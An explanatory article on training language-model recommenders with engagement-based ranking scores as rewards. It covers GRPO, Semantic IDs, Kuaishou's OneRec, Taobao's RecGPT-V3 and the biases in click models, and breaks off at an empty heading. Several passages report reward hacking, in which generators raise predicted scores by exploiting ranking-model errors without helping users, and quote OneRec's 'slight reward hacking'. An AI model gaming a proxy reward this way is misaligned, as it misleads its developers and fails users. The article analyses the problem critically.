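# Ranking models trained on engagement as rewards for language-model recommenders: what they reward

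## What is a ranking model, and how can it train a language model?

A recommender system picks the few items from a large catalogue that a particular person sees next, such as the videos in a feed, the products on a shop's front page or the next song. Most large platforms choose these items by predicting behaviour. The platform keeps an interaction log, which records what it showed each user and what the user did with it. Engineers fit a model to that log to estimate how a given user would respond to a given item. A model that scores items for a user in this way is a ranking model. The recorded behaviour it predicts, such as clicks, watch time, likes and purchases, is usually called engagement.

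In 2025 and 2026, companies and university groups also used ranking models to train language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They had the language models generate recommendations and trained them by reinforcement learning, with the ranking model's score as the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts toward the kind of output that received higher numbers. Here the number is a prediction, so training doesn't require showing the recommendations to users. This makes the method inexpensive, but it also means the language model learns to produce recommendations that score well on whatever the ranking model measures.

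### Retrieval and ranking

A catalogue can hold billions of items, too many for an elaborate model to score each time someone opens an app, so platforms split the work into stages. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement from the perspective of the Chinese retailer JD.com. A retrieval stage selects a few thousand candidates, and a ranking stage rescores them with richer data and a heavier model. Retrieval can be imprecise as long as it does not miss good items, but ranking has to distinguish the good candidates from the great ones. Many platforms add a re-ranking step, which, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, adjusts the order for factors such as diversity and freshness.

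The simplest ranking model predicts one action, usually a click. Each time the platform shows a user an item, it logs a 1 if the user clicks and a 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to bring its output, a number between 0 and 1, closer to these labels. If 30 out of 1,000 showings of cookery videos to people with similar histories ended in a click, a well-fitted model outputs about 0.03 for such a showing.

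A sequence model predicts a user's next item from the order of their past items. The standard example is SASRec, which Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers (a vector), has another vector for each item, and multiplies the two together to get the item's score. Training raises the score of the item that came next and lowers the score of a random item the user never interacted with. This raw score is not a probability, so it is useful mainly for putting items in order. Platforms often use sequence models for retrieval, but because these models score items for a user, they can serve as a reward like any other ranking model. Whoever prepares the data decides what counts as an interaction. In Kang and McAuley's Amazon data, any review counts, whether positive or negative.

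Large platforms mostly want more than one kind of response, and so they build ranking models with several outputs. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, describe the one behind Pinterest's "More like this" feed. A single network estimates the probability that the user will tap an image to enlarge it, save it, click through to the site it came from, or stay on that site for more than 35 seconds. The final score is a weighted sum:

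score = u₁·p(tap) + u₂·p(save) + u₃·p(click) + u₄·p(long click)

Each u is what Pinterest calls a utility weight, which its staff tune to the needs of the business. These weights can change which of two images ranks higher. Suppose image A has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a save, while image B has a 5% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a save, and no other actions count. If a click is worth 1 and a save 5, B scores 0.20 and A scores 0.15. If a save is worth only 2, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.11. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the value the company assigns to a save has changed. Twitter's published ranking formula has the same form. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet as uninteresting,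 and that platforms change such weights often.

### How a language model recommends

A language model has to name the item it recommends, and the simplest way is to write the title. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompt a model with a user's past items and have it generate the title of the next one. An unconstrained model sometimes generates the title of a product that does not exist, so they use constrained decoding, which at every step blocks the tokens that could not lead to a real title.

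The other common way is the Semantic ID, a short code of tokens built so that similar items share some of them. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) brought it into recommendation. A text encoder first turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector. A second network compresses that vector and compares it with a codebook of 256 reference vectors, and the number of the nearest one becomes the first code. The procedure then subtracts that reference vector, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the step with a third. Three codes allow about 16.8 million combinations, and a fourth separates any items that share all three. An item with the code (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32), because the early codes capture broad categories and the later ones finer distinctions. An Atomic ID instead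 gives each item its own single token, which carries no information about similarity.

In some systems, the language model writes tags, short phrases that a retrieval step uses to find items. In others, it writes free text. In *Rec-R1* by Lin, Wang and Qian (2025), the model rewrites a shopper's query or drafts a user profile, and a separate, fixed recommender chooses the items.

Before any reinforcement learning, engineers normally fit the language model to past sequences in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model takes a user's history as input, and training raises the probability of the tokens that spell the item the user went to next. SFT is stable and needs no reward, but each example contains only one right answer. It gives no information about the thousands of other items in the catalogue, some of which would have suited the user nearly as well and most of which would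 not. A ranking model can provide this information because it scores every item.

### The training loop

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, use a particularly clean version of the loop. The language model is small, with half a billion parameters, and has already been through SFT on Amazon data. The reward comes from a SASRec model that they trained on the same users' histories and then froze, so the loop doesn't change it. A reward from a model trained on many users' interaction histories is called a collaborative reward. One round works as follows.

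1. The generator (the language model while it is in training) reads one user's history and produces a group of recommendations, 16 in this experiment. Each of them is a rollout.
2. The frozen SASRec model scores every rollout for that same user.
3. A formula converts the scores into advantages, which measure how far each rollout beat or trailed the rest of its group.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the generator so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

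The sampling in step 1 is slightly awkward for recommendation. There are few valid outputs compared with ordinary writing, so a model that samples at random keeps producing the same items. Tan and colleagues got better results with beam search, which tracks the most probable continuations in parallel and always returns distinct items.

Steps 3 and 4 are the work of an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It is a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with its own group:

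A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the rollout's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Take a group of only four, with a click model as the reward. The mean score is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.031.

| Item | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | +0.05 | +1.62 |

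Training now pushes the generator toward item 4 for this user, away from items 1 and 2, and leaves item 3 alone. (The figures use the population form of the standard deviation. With the sample form they shrink to −0.84, −0.56, 0 and +1.40, and the order is the same.)

The advantages depend only on the relative differences between scores within one user's group. Adding 0.5 to all four scores, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. A user with four poor options therefore produces just as strong an update as a user with four excellent ones, because the least bad item still stands out from its group. Small differences in score also become large differences in advantage. Scores of 0.0502, 0.0503, 0.0505 and 0.0510 give exactly the advantages in the table, although a gap of less than a thousandth between two predicted click rates may be only noise in the ranking model.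 Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when all scores are equal but does little about noise on this scale. Xu and colleagues warn that when the generator already has the right answer near the top, the scores bunch together and the ranking model's noise dominates the update.

In step 4, every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. With Semantic IDs, an update that makes the opening code 10 more likely therefore raises the chances of every item whose ID begins with 10, not only the item that earned the reward.

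Clipping and a KL penalty keep the updates in check. Clipping, inherited from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in a single update. The KL penalty subtracts from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the one produced by SFT. Li and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both set the multiple at 0.001. The penalty is meant partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator raises its reward by exploiting errors in the score while its recommendations fail to improve or get worse.

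### The rule reward

The main alternative to a ranking model's score is the rule reward, which is 1 if the generated item is the one the user interacted with next and 0 otherwise. It is much cruder, but computing it doesn't require training a model, and it involves no prediction that could be wrong.

The reward is nearly always zero. If one rollout out of 16 hits the target, its advantage is about +3.87 and each of the other 15 gets −0.26, however sensible its item. If none hits, all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from the group. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) traces many such groups to the early tokens of the Semantic ID, because the generator can no longer reach the target once it has picked the wrong first code. Tan and colleagues reduce the problem with a ranking term, which penalises a wrong item more heavily the higher the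 generator ranked it. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) uses a similar penalty but gives every rollout zero when the group doesn't contain the target, so its penalty helps only when at least one rollout hits.

A collaborative reward gives graded scores to items that the rule reward scores 0. It separates a near miss from an absurd suggestion, so almost every group contains differences the model can learn from. These finer distinctions are estimates, but the rule reward is also an imperfect measure of what the user likes. Both rewards come from the same logs, and an item that scores 0 under the rule may be one the user would have loved but never saw.

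### Measuring the result

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding the last item in each user's history and checking whether the system recommends it. HR@K, the hit rate, is the share of users whose hidden item appears among the top K recommendations. After SFT and before any reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues' generator with Semantic IDs had an HR@10 of 0.0851 on Amazon Beauty, meaning it ranked the hidden item in its top ten for roughly 1,340 of 15,750 test users. NDCG@K also accounts for the item's position. With a single hidden item per user, each user's score is 1 if the item comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it falls outside the top K, and NDCG@K is the average of these scores.

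These numbers are hard to compare between papers. Kang and McAuley reported a hit rate of 0.4854 for SASRec on a dataset also named Amazon Beauty, nearly six times as high. But SASRec had to pick the hidden item out of 101 candidates, while Li and colleagues' generator had to find it in a catalogue of 7,819, and the two teams used different versions of the data.

Platforms test changes on real users with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new system and compare what the two groups do. Jiang and colleagues tested a change to Pinterest's ranking model on 24 million users over two months and found 0.1% more active users. A/B tests measure how people respond to recommendations they actually see, which no offline measure can do, but the response they measure is usually still engagement.

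### Three gaps between the score and the user

Presumably, a recommender should provide user benefit, which is how much better off a recommendation leaves the user, by the user's own considered judgement. No log contains this, so training uses the ranking model's score as a reward proxy, a measurable substitute. The score can diverge from user benefit at three points.

The ranking model's score differs from true engagement even on logged items. For a video that the platform has shown thousands of times, the model may predict a click rate of 5% when the real rate is 3%. Held-out data from the log can reveal much of this ordinary prediction error.

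A generator may propose items that are missing from the logs used to train the ranking model. Users can respond only to what the platform showed them, which distorts the logged data, a problem known as exposure bias. Xu and colleagues warn that a ranking model may be accurate on items with plenty of exposure and unreliable on new or obscure ones. In the ordinary pipeline, the ranking model scores only the items that the retrieval stage selects. A generator in training can propose anything in the catalogue, or any text at all if it writes freely, and the reward pushes it toward outputs with high scores, whether or not those scores are correct.

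Engagement is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Google's *Scoring*, a page from an introductory course for engineers, warns that a badly chosen scoring function can favour click-bait or overly long content. Better prediction would not fix this. A model that predicted every click correctly would still reward click-bait, because people do click on it.

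## Which recommenders are trained this way, and what do they gain?

Engineers who train against a ranking model's score often acknowledge that it is imperfect. They use it because the rule reward gives a generator too little to learn from, and because testing every recommendation on real users would be slow and risky. Two of the fullest accounts come from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou and the shopping platform Taobao, and both report gains in live tests. It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from the reward, since companies usually introduce a new generator along with several other changes.

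### The case for a ranking model's score

A study at Facebook shows that the rule reward can add little. In *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the Semantic ID of the next group post a user would like, share, comment on or save. After SFT, the target post appeared in the model's top ten for 6.67% of test users. After 1,000 further steps of GRPO with the rule reward, this hit rate had fallen slightly, to 6.51%. Roughly 95% of the rollout groups provided no learning signal, nearly always because no rollout had hit the target. A second run added a bonus for ranking the target post higher, but it also ended at 6.51% because the bonus applies only when a rollout hits the target.

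The Facebook team offers another explanation: reinforcement learning may have little left to improve, because each output is only three tokens long and SFT has already trained the model on the right choice for each one. A denser reward would not change that. As a remedy, the team suggests partial credit for a rollout whose ID begins with the same codes as the target's, and does not propose a ranking model.

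A learned score eliminates nearly all the groups in which every candidate gets the same reward. In Taobao's *MARS Technical Report* (2026), a small language model chooses the settings of each user's recommendation pipeline, such as which retrieval sources to use and how to weight the scores. The engineers replay each proposed setting on stored data, and a frozen model of clicks and purchases scores the resulting list. When they instead used a formula that matched the list against logged behaviour, 26.13% of sampled outputs scored zero, and all the candidates tied in 52.46% of requests. The learned reward cut these shares to 0.06% and 0.00015%.

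Those figures show how often training receives a signal, but a frequent signal can still be wrong. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) includes a small test of how much a denser signal helps. A click model ranks each group of candidates, and the reward marks the top K as positives. On a dataset of toys, as K increased, the HR@10 of a generator trained with GRPO rose from 0.0599 to 0.0637, then fell to 0.0548 at the largest K.

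Kuaishou's engineers have another reason for wanting a score on every item: a generator fitted to past sequences learns only from videos that the old recommender showed, so they think it cannot perform better than that recommender. A reward model can score videos that the user has never been shown. But this helps only if those scores are accurate, and the reward model was trained on the same logs.

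The score is also specific to each user, and its training labels cost almost nothing. Chatbot developers often pay people to compare answers, whereas a platform's users label the items they are shown by clicking or scrolling past. Kuaishou's training pipeline takes in about 18 billion examples a day.

### OneRec's preference score

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single network that handles both retrieval and ranking at Kuaishou. It serves about a quarter of requests in the main feeds of Kuaishou and its sister app Kuaishou Lite, which have 400 million daily users. The network generates a video's Semantic ID as three codes. It has the architecture of a language model, but its engineers trained it on viewing histories instead of ordinary text.

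Kuaishou's engineers object that hand-set weights, like those in Pinterest's formula, are imprecise and take no account of differences between users. Their alternative is a neural network that outputs one number, the P-Score (for "preference score"). The network has a branch, or tower, for each kind of response, such as a click, a long view or a like, and each tower learns to predict its own response. The towers' internal states then feed a final layer, along with the network's representations of the user and the video. That layer outputs a single value p between 0 and 1, and training compares p with all the recorded responses at once:

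loss = Σ wₐ · [−yₐ log p − (1 − yₐ) log(1 − p)]

Here yₐ is 1 if the user took action a and 0 if not, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The engineers adjust the weights until the score orders videos better on every objective.

The loss has a simple minimum. For a given user and video, the best possible p is the weighted average of the true probabilities:

p* = Σ wₐ P(a) / Σ wₐ

Suppose a long view has weight 1 and a like has weight 3. A video with a 40% chance of a long view and a 4% chance of a like should then score (0.40 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.13. This is Pinterest's weighted sum divided by a constant. As at Pinterest, the probabilities differ between users, but the weights in the published loss are the same for everyone. A perfectly fitted P-Score would therefore give a like the same weight for every user, and the personalised weighting that the engineers describe could arise only if the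 fit were imperfect.

Reinforcement learning runs alongside continued fine-tuning on live data. The engineers discard the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time and sample 1% of the users from the remaining sessions. The generator produces 512 videos for each of these users, the P-Score network scores them, and a variant of GRPO uses the scores to update the generator. This variant limits how much a negative advantage can affect an update. It has no KL penalty because the fine-tuning already keeps the generator stable.

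After this training, more than half of the generated IDs matched no existing video. The engineers attribute this to lowering the probability of many poor videos, which they say concentrates probability on the generator's current favourite and leaves some valid codes no more likely than invalid ones. They added a format reward that gives each of five randomly chosen rollouts an advantage of 1 if it matches a real video. The share of valid IDs rose to 95%, and watch time rose by 0.30%.

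To study the effect of reinforcement learning more closely, the engineers replaced the P-Score with a single prediction from their existing ranking model, the probability that the user will view the video (the view-through rate). They tested generators on live traffic with and without this training, varying the number of videos generated per request. The last three columns compare each generator with Kuaishou's old recommender, and each arrow goes from the result without reinforcement learning to the result with it.

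| Videos generated | Predicted view-through rate | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1978 → 0.2138 | +1.62% → +3.17% | −0.10% → +0.39% | −4.18% → −9.87% |
| 128 | 0.2239 → 0.2387 | +4.61% → +5.22% | +1.11% → +1.49% | −12.75% → −15.06% |
| 512 | 0.2444 → 0.2494 | +6.32% → +5.88% | +1.66% → +1.75% | −15.54% → −13.88% |

With 32 videos per request, reinforcement learning increased total watch time but reduced the number of videos people viewed. The average time per video works out to about 14% above the old recommender's, compared with 6% before the training. Kuaishou's engineers accept that this reward does not necessarily mean a better recommendation. With 512 videos, the benefit mostly disappeared, and watch time fell slightly while the predicted rate still rose. A generator that produces that many candidates will include most of the high-scoring videos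 anyway.

In another comparison, the engineers first trained on rollouts from the original pre-trained generator, and then on rollouts from the generator as it changed. The second method raised the reward, the predicted view-through rate, by a further 5.61%, but raised time in the app by only 0.04%. They attribute this to a poorly defined reward, which led to what they call "slight reward hacking".

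The P-Score avoided the fall in videos viewed. Compared with OneRec without this reward, it raised watch time by 0.21%, time in the app by 0.26% and videos viewed by 0.17% on Kuaishou. On Kuaishou Lite the gains were 0.71%, 0.22% and 0.35%. These gains are small, but Kuaishou regards a change of 0.1% in app time as statistically significant. Because the comparison changes only the reward, it is good evidence that training on a learned score can increase engagement on a large platform. All three metrics measure engagement, so they provide little evidence about user benefit.

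OneRec's reported gains in app time are larger, at 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, but they depend on a second use of the reward model. In a one-week test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, the trained generator alone raised app time by only 0.01% over the old system, while likes fell 2.00% and follows fell 2.88%. The large gains appeared when a reward model also selected among the generated videos before users saw them, and likes then rose 2.43%. Most of the reported improvement therefore comes from this selection step, which a platform could use without training the generator on the reward model's score.

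Kuaishou's engineers also value being able to correct the recommender through its reward. Content farms on the platform clip and repackage videos of uneven quality, and under OneRec their share of what users saw grew significantly unless a filter removed them afterwards. The engineers set a target share and, whenever the farms exceeded it, multiplied the P-Scores of the farms' videos by a factor between 0 and 1 during training. The farms' exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app time held steady. This was simpler than patching several stages of a pipeline, but it depended on someone noticing the problem and being able to identify the videos. None of the responses behind the P-Score records whether a video is original, so the engineers had to make that judgement themselves.

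The OneRec Technical Report calls the design of its reward system "still very rudimentary", although it also uses the P-Score to compare versions of the generator offline. OneRec's successor, OneRec-V2, turned to direct user feedback for its rewards.

### RecGPT-V3 and ranking feedback

Unlike OneRec, Taobao's recommender keeps ranking as a separate stage. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 14 billion parameters that reads a shopper's recent clicks and a condensed memory of their past behaviour, then writes tags for what the shopper may want next, along with Semantic IDs. A retrieval model finds matching items, and Taobao's production ranking model largely determines which of them the shopper sees.

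The previous version, RecGPT-V2, based its reward on a hit rate, the share of a user's held-out items that appeared among the retrieved candidates. Taobao's engineers found two faults with this reward. Rollouts in a group often received the same score. The reward was also calculated outside the serving pipeline, so an output could score well in training even though the ranking model placed its items too low for anyone to see.

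Their replacement is Reinforcement Learning from Ranking Feedback. For each rollout, the system retrieves items with the generated tags, scores them with the production ranking model, and averages the 100 highest scores:

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) / 100

The generator receives r only if its output also reaches minimum scores for alignment, diversity and length. Otherwise, it receives 0. A set of near-identical tags can therefore receive 0 for lack of diversity, even if it retrieves a hundred items with excellent scores. The alignment score comes from another model, trained on people's comparisons of pairs of tags. The system thus uses human judgements to check that outputs meet a minimum standard, while predicted clicks determine the reward for those that pass.

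Agreement with the pipeline helps because a good candidate is useful only if it reaches the screen, but it also removes a check. If the ranking model overrates some group of items, the generator learns to propose them, and the ranking model then puts them in front of shoppers. A retrieval stage with a different objective might have left them out. One likely error of this kind is overrating popular items. Taobao's engineers warn that clicks partly reflect an item's popularity, so training a retrieval model on clicks alone favours popular items over those that fit the shopper's intent. They added a relevance term to their retrieval model's training to counter this.

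In the report's ablation, a test that adds the parts of a system one at a time, adding reinforcement learning raised HR@30 from 0.3462 to 0.3693 and the mean score of the top 100 retrieved items from 0.0649 to 0.0679. The second figure is the reward itself, so its increase shows that the optimisation worked, not that shoppers liked the results. HR@30 is more informative because it compares the output with what users later clicked, but it counts a hit whenever the category is right, even if the product is different. The ablation also has no version trained on the old hit-rate reward, so it cannot show that ranking feedback is better.

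In live A/B tests, RecGPT-V3 and RecGPT-V2 each received 1% of Taobao's traffic. The new version did better on every reported measure:

| Measure | Main feed | Item recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to item pages | +1.28% | +3.08% |
| Click-through rate | +1.00% | +0.98% |
| Completed transactions | +1.97% | +3.10% |
| Value of goods sold | +3.97% | +7.51% |

These are commercially large effects, and the rise in purchases suggests that the system does more than attract idle clicks. But the A/B test compares whole systems, so it cannot isolate the new reward's effect on users. Besides changing the reward, the engineers introduced the condensed memory, added Semantic IDs, rebuilt the retrieval model and compressed the language model's reasoning from thousands of tokens to ten. The offline ablation does isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it did not involve users.

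### Rewards from search metrics and simulated users

A graded reward can also come from a ranking metric instead of a click prediction. In Rec-R1, a language model writes queries for a fixed recommender, and the reward is the NDCG@100 of the recommender's results, measured against the items that the dataset lists as correct. If there is one correct product and a new query lifts it from 80th place to 20th, the reward rises from about 0.16 to 0.23, so the model learns from an improvement that the rule reward would miss. Lin and colleagues prefer such metrics to a trained reward model partly because this "helps mitigate reward hacking". The method also needs no example queries from people or a stronger model. Lin and colleagues argue that such examples would limit the model anyway, because a model that learns by imitation converges on whatever it imitates.

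On searches for video games, Rec-R1 raised the NDCG@100 of a simple keyword search engine from 12.44 to 33.89. About a third of that gain needed no reinforcement learning, since the same language model reached 19.63 before training. When predicting a shopper's next purchase, Rec-R1 put the right item in its top ten 6.00% of the time for products absent from the training data, against 3.70% for the best specialised model. For products in the training data, it did so 3.53% of the time, against 4.09% for the best specialised model. Purchase histories contain patterns that are hard to express as a search query, and the specialised models learn those patterns directly.

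A more ambitious approach replaces the ranking model with a simulated user. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on engagement logs from a Chinese short-video platform. Given a user's history and a new item, the simulator predicts whether the user will like, share, save or dislike the item, and what comment the user might write. The team then froze the simulator and used it to train a much smaller recommender for books, films and local businesses. The recommender proposes eight items for the same history, and the simulator's predicted rating of each, from 1 to 5, is the reward. Logs don't contain such comparisons, because a real user's state changes slightly after responding to each item.

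The recommender had to pick the item a user actually preferred from a short list. It was right 41.91% of the time for books, 42.84% for films and 37.95% for local businesses, ahead of far larger general models such as OpenAI's o3 (37.21%, 40.15% and 33.10%). A recommender of the same size that imitated the simulator's written reasoning reached 39.53%, 41.18% and 34.55%, so learning from the simulated ratings added roughly two to three points.

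For films, the simulated ratings correlated with real ones at 0.70, which is fairly strong for a model that learned from short videos in another language. But the simulator predicted the exact rating only 34.47% of the time. The team ran no test with live users. They measured the recommender's success over ten successive recommendations in the same simulator that had supplied the reward, so the result doesn't show whether real people would have stayed satisfied.

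### Tests closer to the reward itself

Tests of some deployed systems show more clearly what the reward contributes, which is less than the headline figures suggest. In *EAGER*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Alibaba's international shopping business to suggest searches to shoppers who had just clicked on an item. The reward combined a click predictor with eight rules on things like format and repetition. (Meta has similarly used predicted responses to train a model that writes advertising text.) In a nine-day test on 5% of traffic, adding EAGER's suggestions to the existing system raised the number of payments by 3.49%. But when the team removed reinforcement learning from the training, the share of cases with a relevant suggestion fell only from 93.82% to 93.76%, while the score for following the rules fell from 9.16 to 7.21. Yuan and colleagues conclude that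 reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to follow business rules. The click reward can therefore explain little of the measured relevance.

At JD.com, Xu and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO with a ranking model's score as the reward improved some offline reward measures but did not significantly change the main engagement measures in a live test. A version that held back updates where the score looked unreliable produced small, significant gains. *WeGR* (2026) reports that a generator for commercial search performed worse when trained on an industrial ranking model's scores than when trained on observed clicks and orders, even though observed responses are much sparser. *WeGR* attributes this to the ranking model having learned from items that earlier stages had already filtered, while the generator explored the whole catalogue.

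A test at the shopping platform Shopee also measured users' opinions of the service. Shopee's customer-service chatbot suggests questions as soon as a customer opens it, and *RGAlign-Rec* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a click-trained ranking model to improve those suggestions. Four language models each predict what the customer wants to ask. The ranking model orders the available questions using each prediction, and the prediction that produces the best ordering becomes a training example for the language model that Shopee deploys. This method fine-tunes the language model on selected examples without a reinforcement-learning loop, but the ranking model still determines what the language model learns.

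Giving the ranking model a language model's guess had already raised clicks on the top three suggestions by 0.98% and customer satisfaction, the share of customers' ratings that were good, by 0.17%. Training the language model on the ranking model's choices, and then refitting the ranking model to match, raised clicks by another 0.13%. The top three suggestions also contained the customer's real problem slightly more often, according to a language model that read the full conversations. But satisfaction fell by 0.21%, which an evaluation based only on clicks would have missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot got better at finding the right question while the quality of its answers held satisfaction back. The fall is small and has no reported margin of error, so it may be noise.

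## What does a ranking model's score estimate?

The output of a click model is an estimate of one conditional probability. It is the chance of a recorded action, given this user, this item, this context, and the fact that an earlier system chose to show the item. AlgoMaster, a teaching site for software engineers, writes a social feed's comment prediction as P(comment | u, p, shown), where u is the user and p the post. With the context added (the time of day, say, or the device), the general form is:

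score ≈ P(action | user, item, context, shown by the old system)

A reward for a generator should measure something else, namely what changes if the system recommends the item. Write Y(1) for what the user does if the system recommends it, and Y(0) for what the same user would do at the same moment if it did not. The effect of the recommendation is:

effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E is the expected value for that user and context. Only one of the two ever happens, so no log contains the effect in a single case. A click model estimates something like the first term alone, and it learns even that only from the pairs of users and items that the old system brought together. These are problems even for a company that wants nothing except clicks.

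### Which items reached which users

Suppose 1,000 people have similar shopping histories, and 100 of them searched for tents this week. The old recommender shows a tent only to those 100, and 12 of them click. If it had also shown the tent to the other 900, nine of them (1%) would have clicked, making the click rate for the whole group 2.1%. But a ranking model that takes shopping histories as input, and not searches, learns from the 100 people who were shown the tent and predicts a 12% click rate for all 1,000.

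Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a response is logged depends on what it would have been. Adding searches to the model's inputs changes the error but doesn't remove it, because the model still has no examples of how people who didn't search respond to the tent and has to extrapolate. An ordinary retrieval stage would rarely suggest a tent for those people, but a generator in training may.

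Sequence models have a different problem. Most of the random items that SASRec's training marks down never appeared on the user's screen. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RecoReward*, describe a Kuaishou system that trains a language model to write descriptions of live streams. They caution that users with no recorded interaction with a streamer are not users who saw the stream and disliked it. When a model treats the two alike, its score absorbs the old system's choices:

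P(interaction) = P(shown) × P(action | shown)

Suppose a music service shows song A to half its users and 4% of them play it, so A enters the histories of 2% of users. It shows song B to 5% of users and 10% of them play it, so B enters the histories of 0.5%. Even if the service picked both audiences at random, a model fitted to the histories will tend to score A above B, although users who are shown B are two and a half times as likely to play it. If SASRec's loss pairs each real next item with one negative drawn evenly from a catalogue of N items, the score that minimizes the loss is log(N × p), where p is the probability that the item comes next in the log. (This ignores that the sampling skips items the user already has.) Anything that raises p raises the score, including how often the earlier recommender showed the item.

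Cautious estimates of click rates can produce popularity bias. Suppose a model adds 100 imaginary showings to each item's record, at the catalogue's average click rate of 2%. A hit with 50,000 clicks in a million showings gets an estimate of 5.0%. A new item that is just as good, with one click in 20 showings, gets (1 + 2) / (20 + 100) = 2.5%. The caution is sensible because 20 showings are little evidence, and neural networks do something comparable when they fall back on an item's category. But the platform then shows the hit again, and the new item never gets the showings that would correct its estimate. Xu and colleagues describe how this affects training at JD.com. Where the ranking model is unreliable, it can score popular products above the one the user chose, and the update then pushes the generator away from the user's choice. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* makes the broader criticism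 that models matching patterns in past behaviour amplify the interests a user has already revealed and narrow what the user sees.

Some of an item's popularity is real information about its quality, so it would be a mistake to strip all of it out. Mu and colleagues remove part of something similar. Their reward takes a description's average match with users who engaged with the streamer, then subtracts a multiple of its average match with active users who did not. Without the subtraction, a bland description that suits everybody can score well. On users from a later period, the corrected score placed a member of the streamer's audience above an outsider 80.5% of the time, up from 76.0%. The correction therefore seems to remove more noise than signal, though Mu and colleagues still call the result a proxy and do not treat it as a measure of causal preference. (How much a score common to all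 users matters in reinforcement learning is a question for later.)

### Position and length

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom. The usual model of this splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(attractive)

The probability of a click is the chance that the user examines the item, which depends on its position, times the item's appeal, which varies by user and item. Suppose the old system puts an item with an appeal of 0.05 in first place, where users examine 80% of items. It gets 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 clicks per showing. Another item has an appeal of 0.10 but is in fifth place, where users examine only 20%, so it gets 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. A model fitted to these clicks without accounting for position predicts 0.04 and 0.02, and so ranks the less appealing item higher. If both items appear in one group of rollouts, the generator learns to propose the one that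 the old system placed first.

Watch time favours long videos, because they offer more seconds to watch. A 60-second video that people abandon halfway gets 30 seconds of watch time, while a 10-second clip that everyone finishes gets 10. Predicting the share watched favours short clips instead, with 0.5 for the long video and 1.0 for the clip. Thresholds on time spent have a similar bias. Pinterest counts a click as "long" only if it lasts more than 35 seconds, so a web page that answers a question in 20 seconds can never qualify. One remedy, used by OneRec-V2, is to compare a viewing only with viewings of videos of similar length.

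### What the user would have done anyway

Suppose a shopper buys the same coffee every month. The chance of a purchase is 0.60 if the shop recommends the coffee today and 0.58 if it doesn't, because the shopper will probably search for it anyway. For a coffee grinder the shopper has never come across, the chance is 0.06 with a recommendation and 0.01 without.

| Item | Chance of purchase if recommended | Chance if not | Effect |
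|---|---|---|---|
| Usual coffee | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| New grinder | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A model that predicts purchases perfectly scores the coffee ten times as high as the grinder, although recommending the grinder causes two and a half times as many extra sales. If these two rollouts make up the whole group, GRPO gives the coffee an advantage of +1 and the grinder −1. Rewarding the extra sales each recommendation causes would reverse the signs.

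GRPO removes one part of the problem, the watch time that a replacement video would have earned. On a short-video feed, hardly anyone would have found the same video on their own, so the video should be compared with whatever the feed would have played instead. If a clip holds someone for 30 seconds and its replacement would have held them for 28, the platform gains only two seconds. The replacement is the same for every rollout in the group, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels its watch time. The coffee problem remains because the chance that someone would have bought the item anyway differs from item to item.

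An item's effect also depends on what appears around it. For example, a fifth clip of the same goal adds little to the first four. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in August 2026, X's ranking model scores each post without reference to the other candidates. X then lowers the scores of repeated authors, so that an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and a further step penalises posts that resemble one another. A reward based only on the ranking model's score would omit these adjustments.

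### The operator's weights

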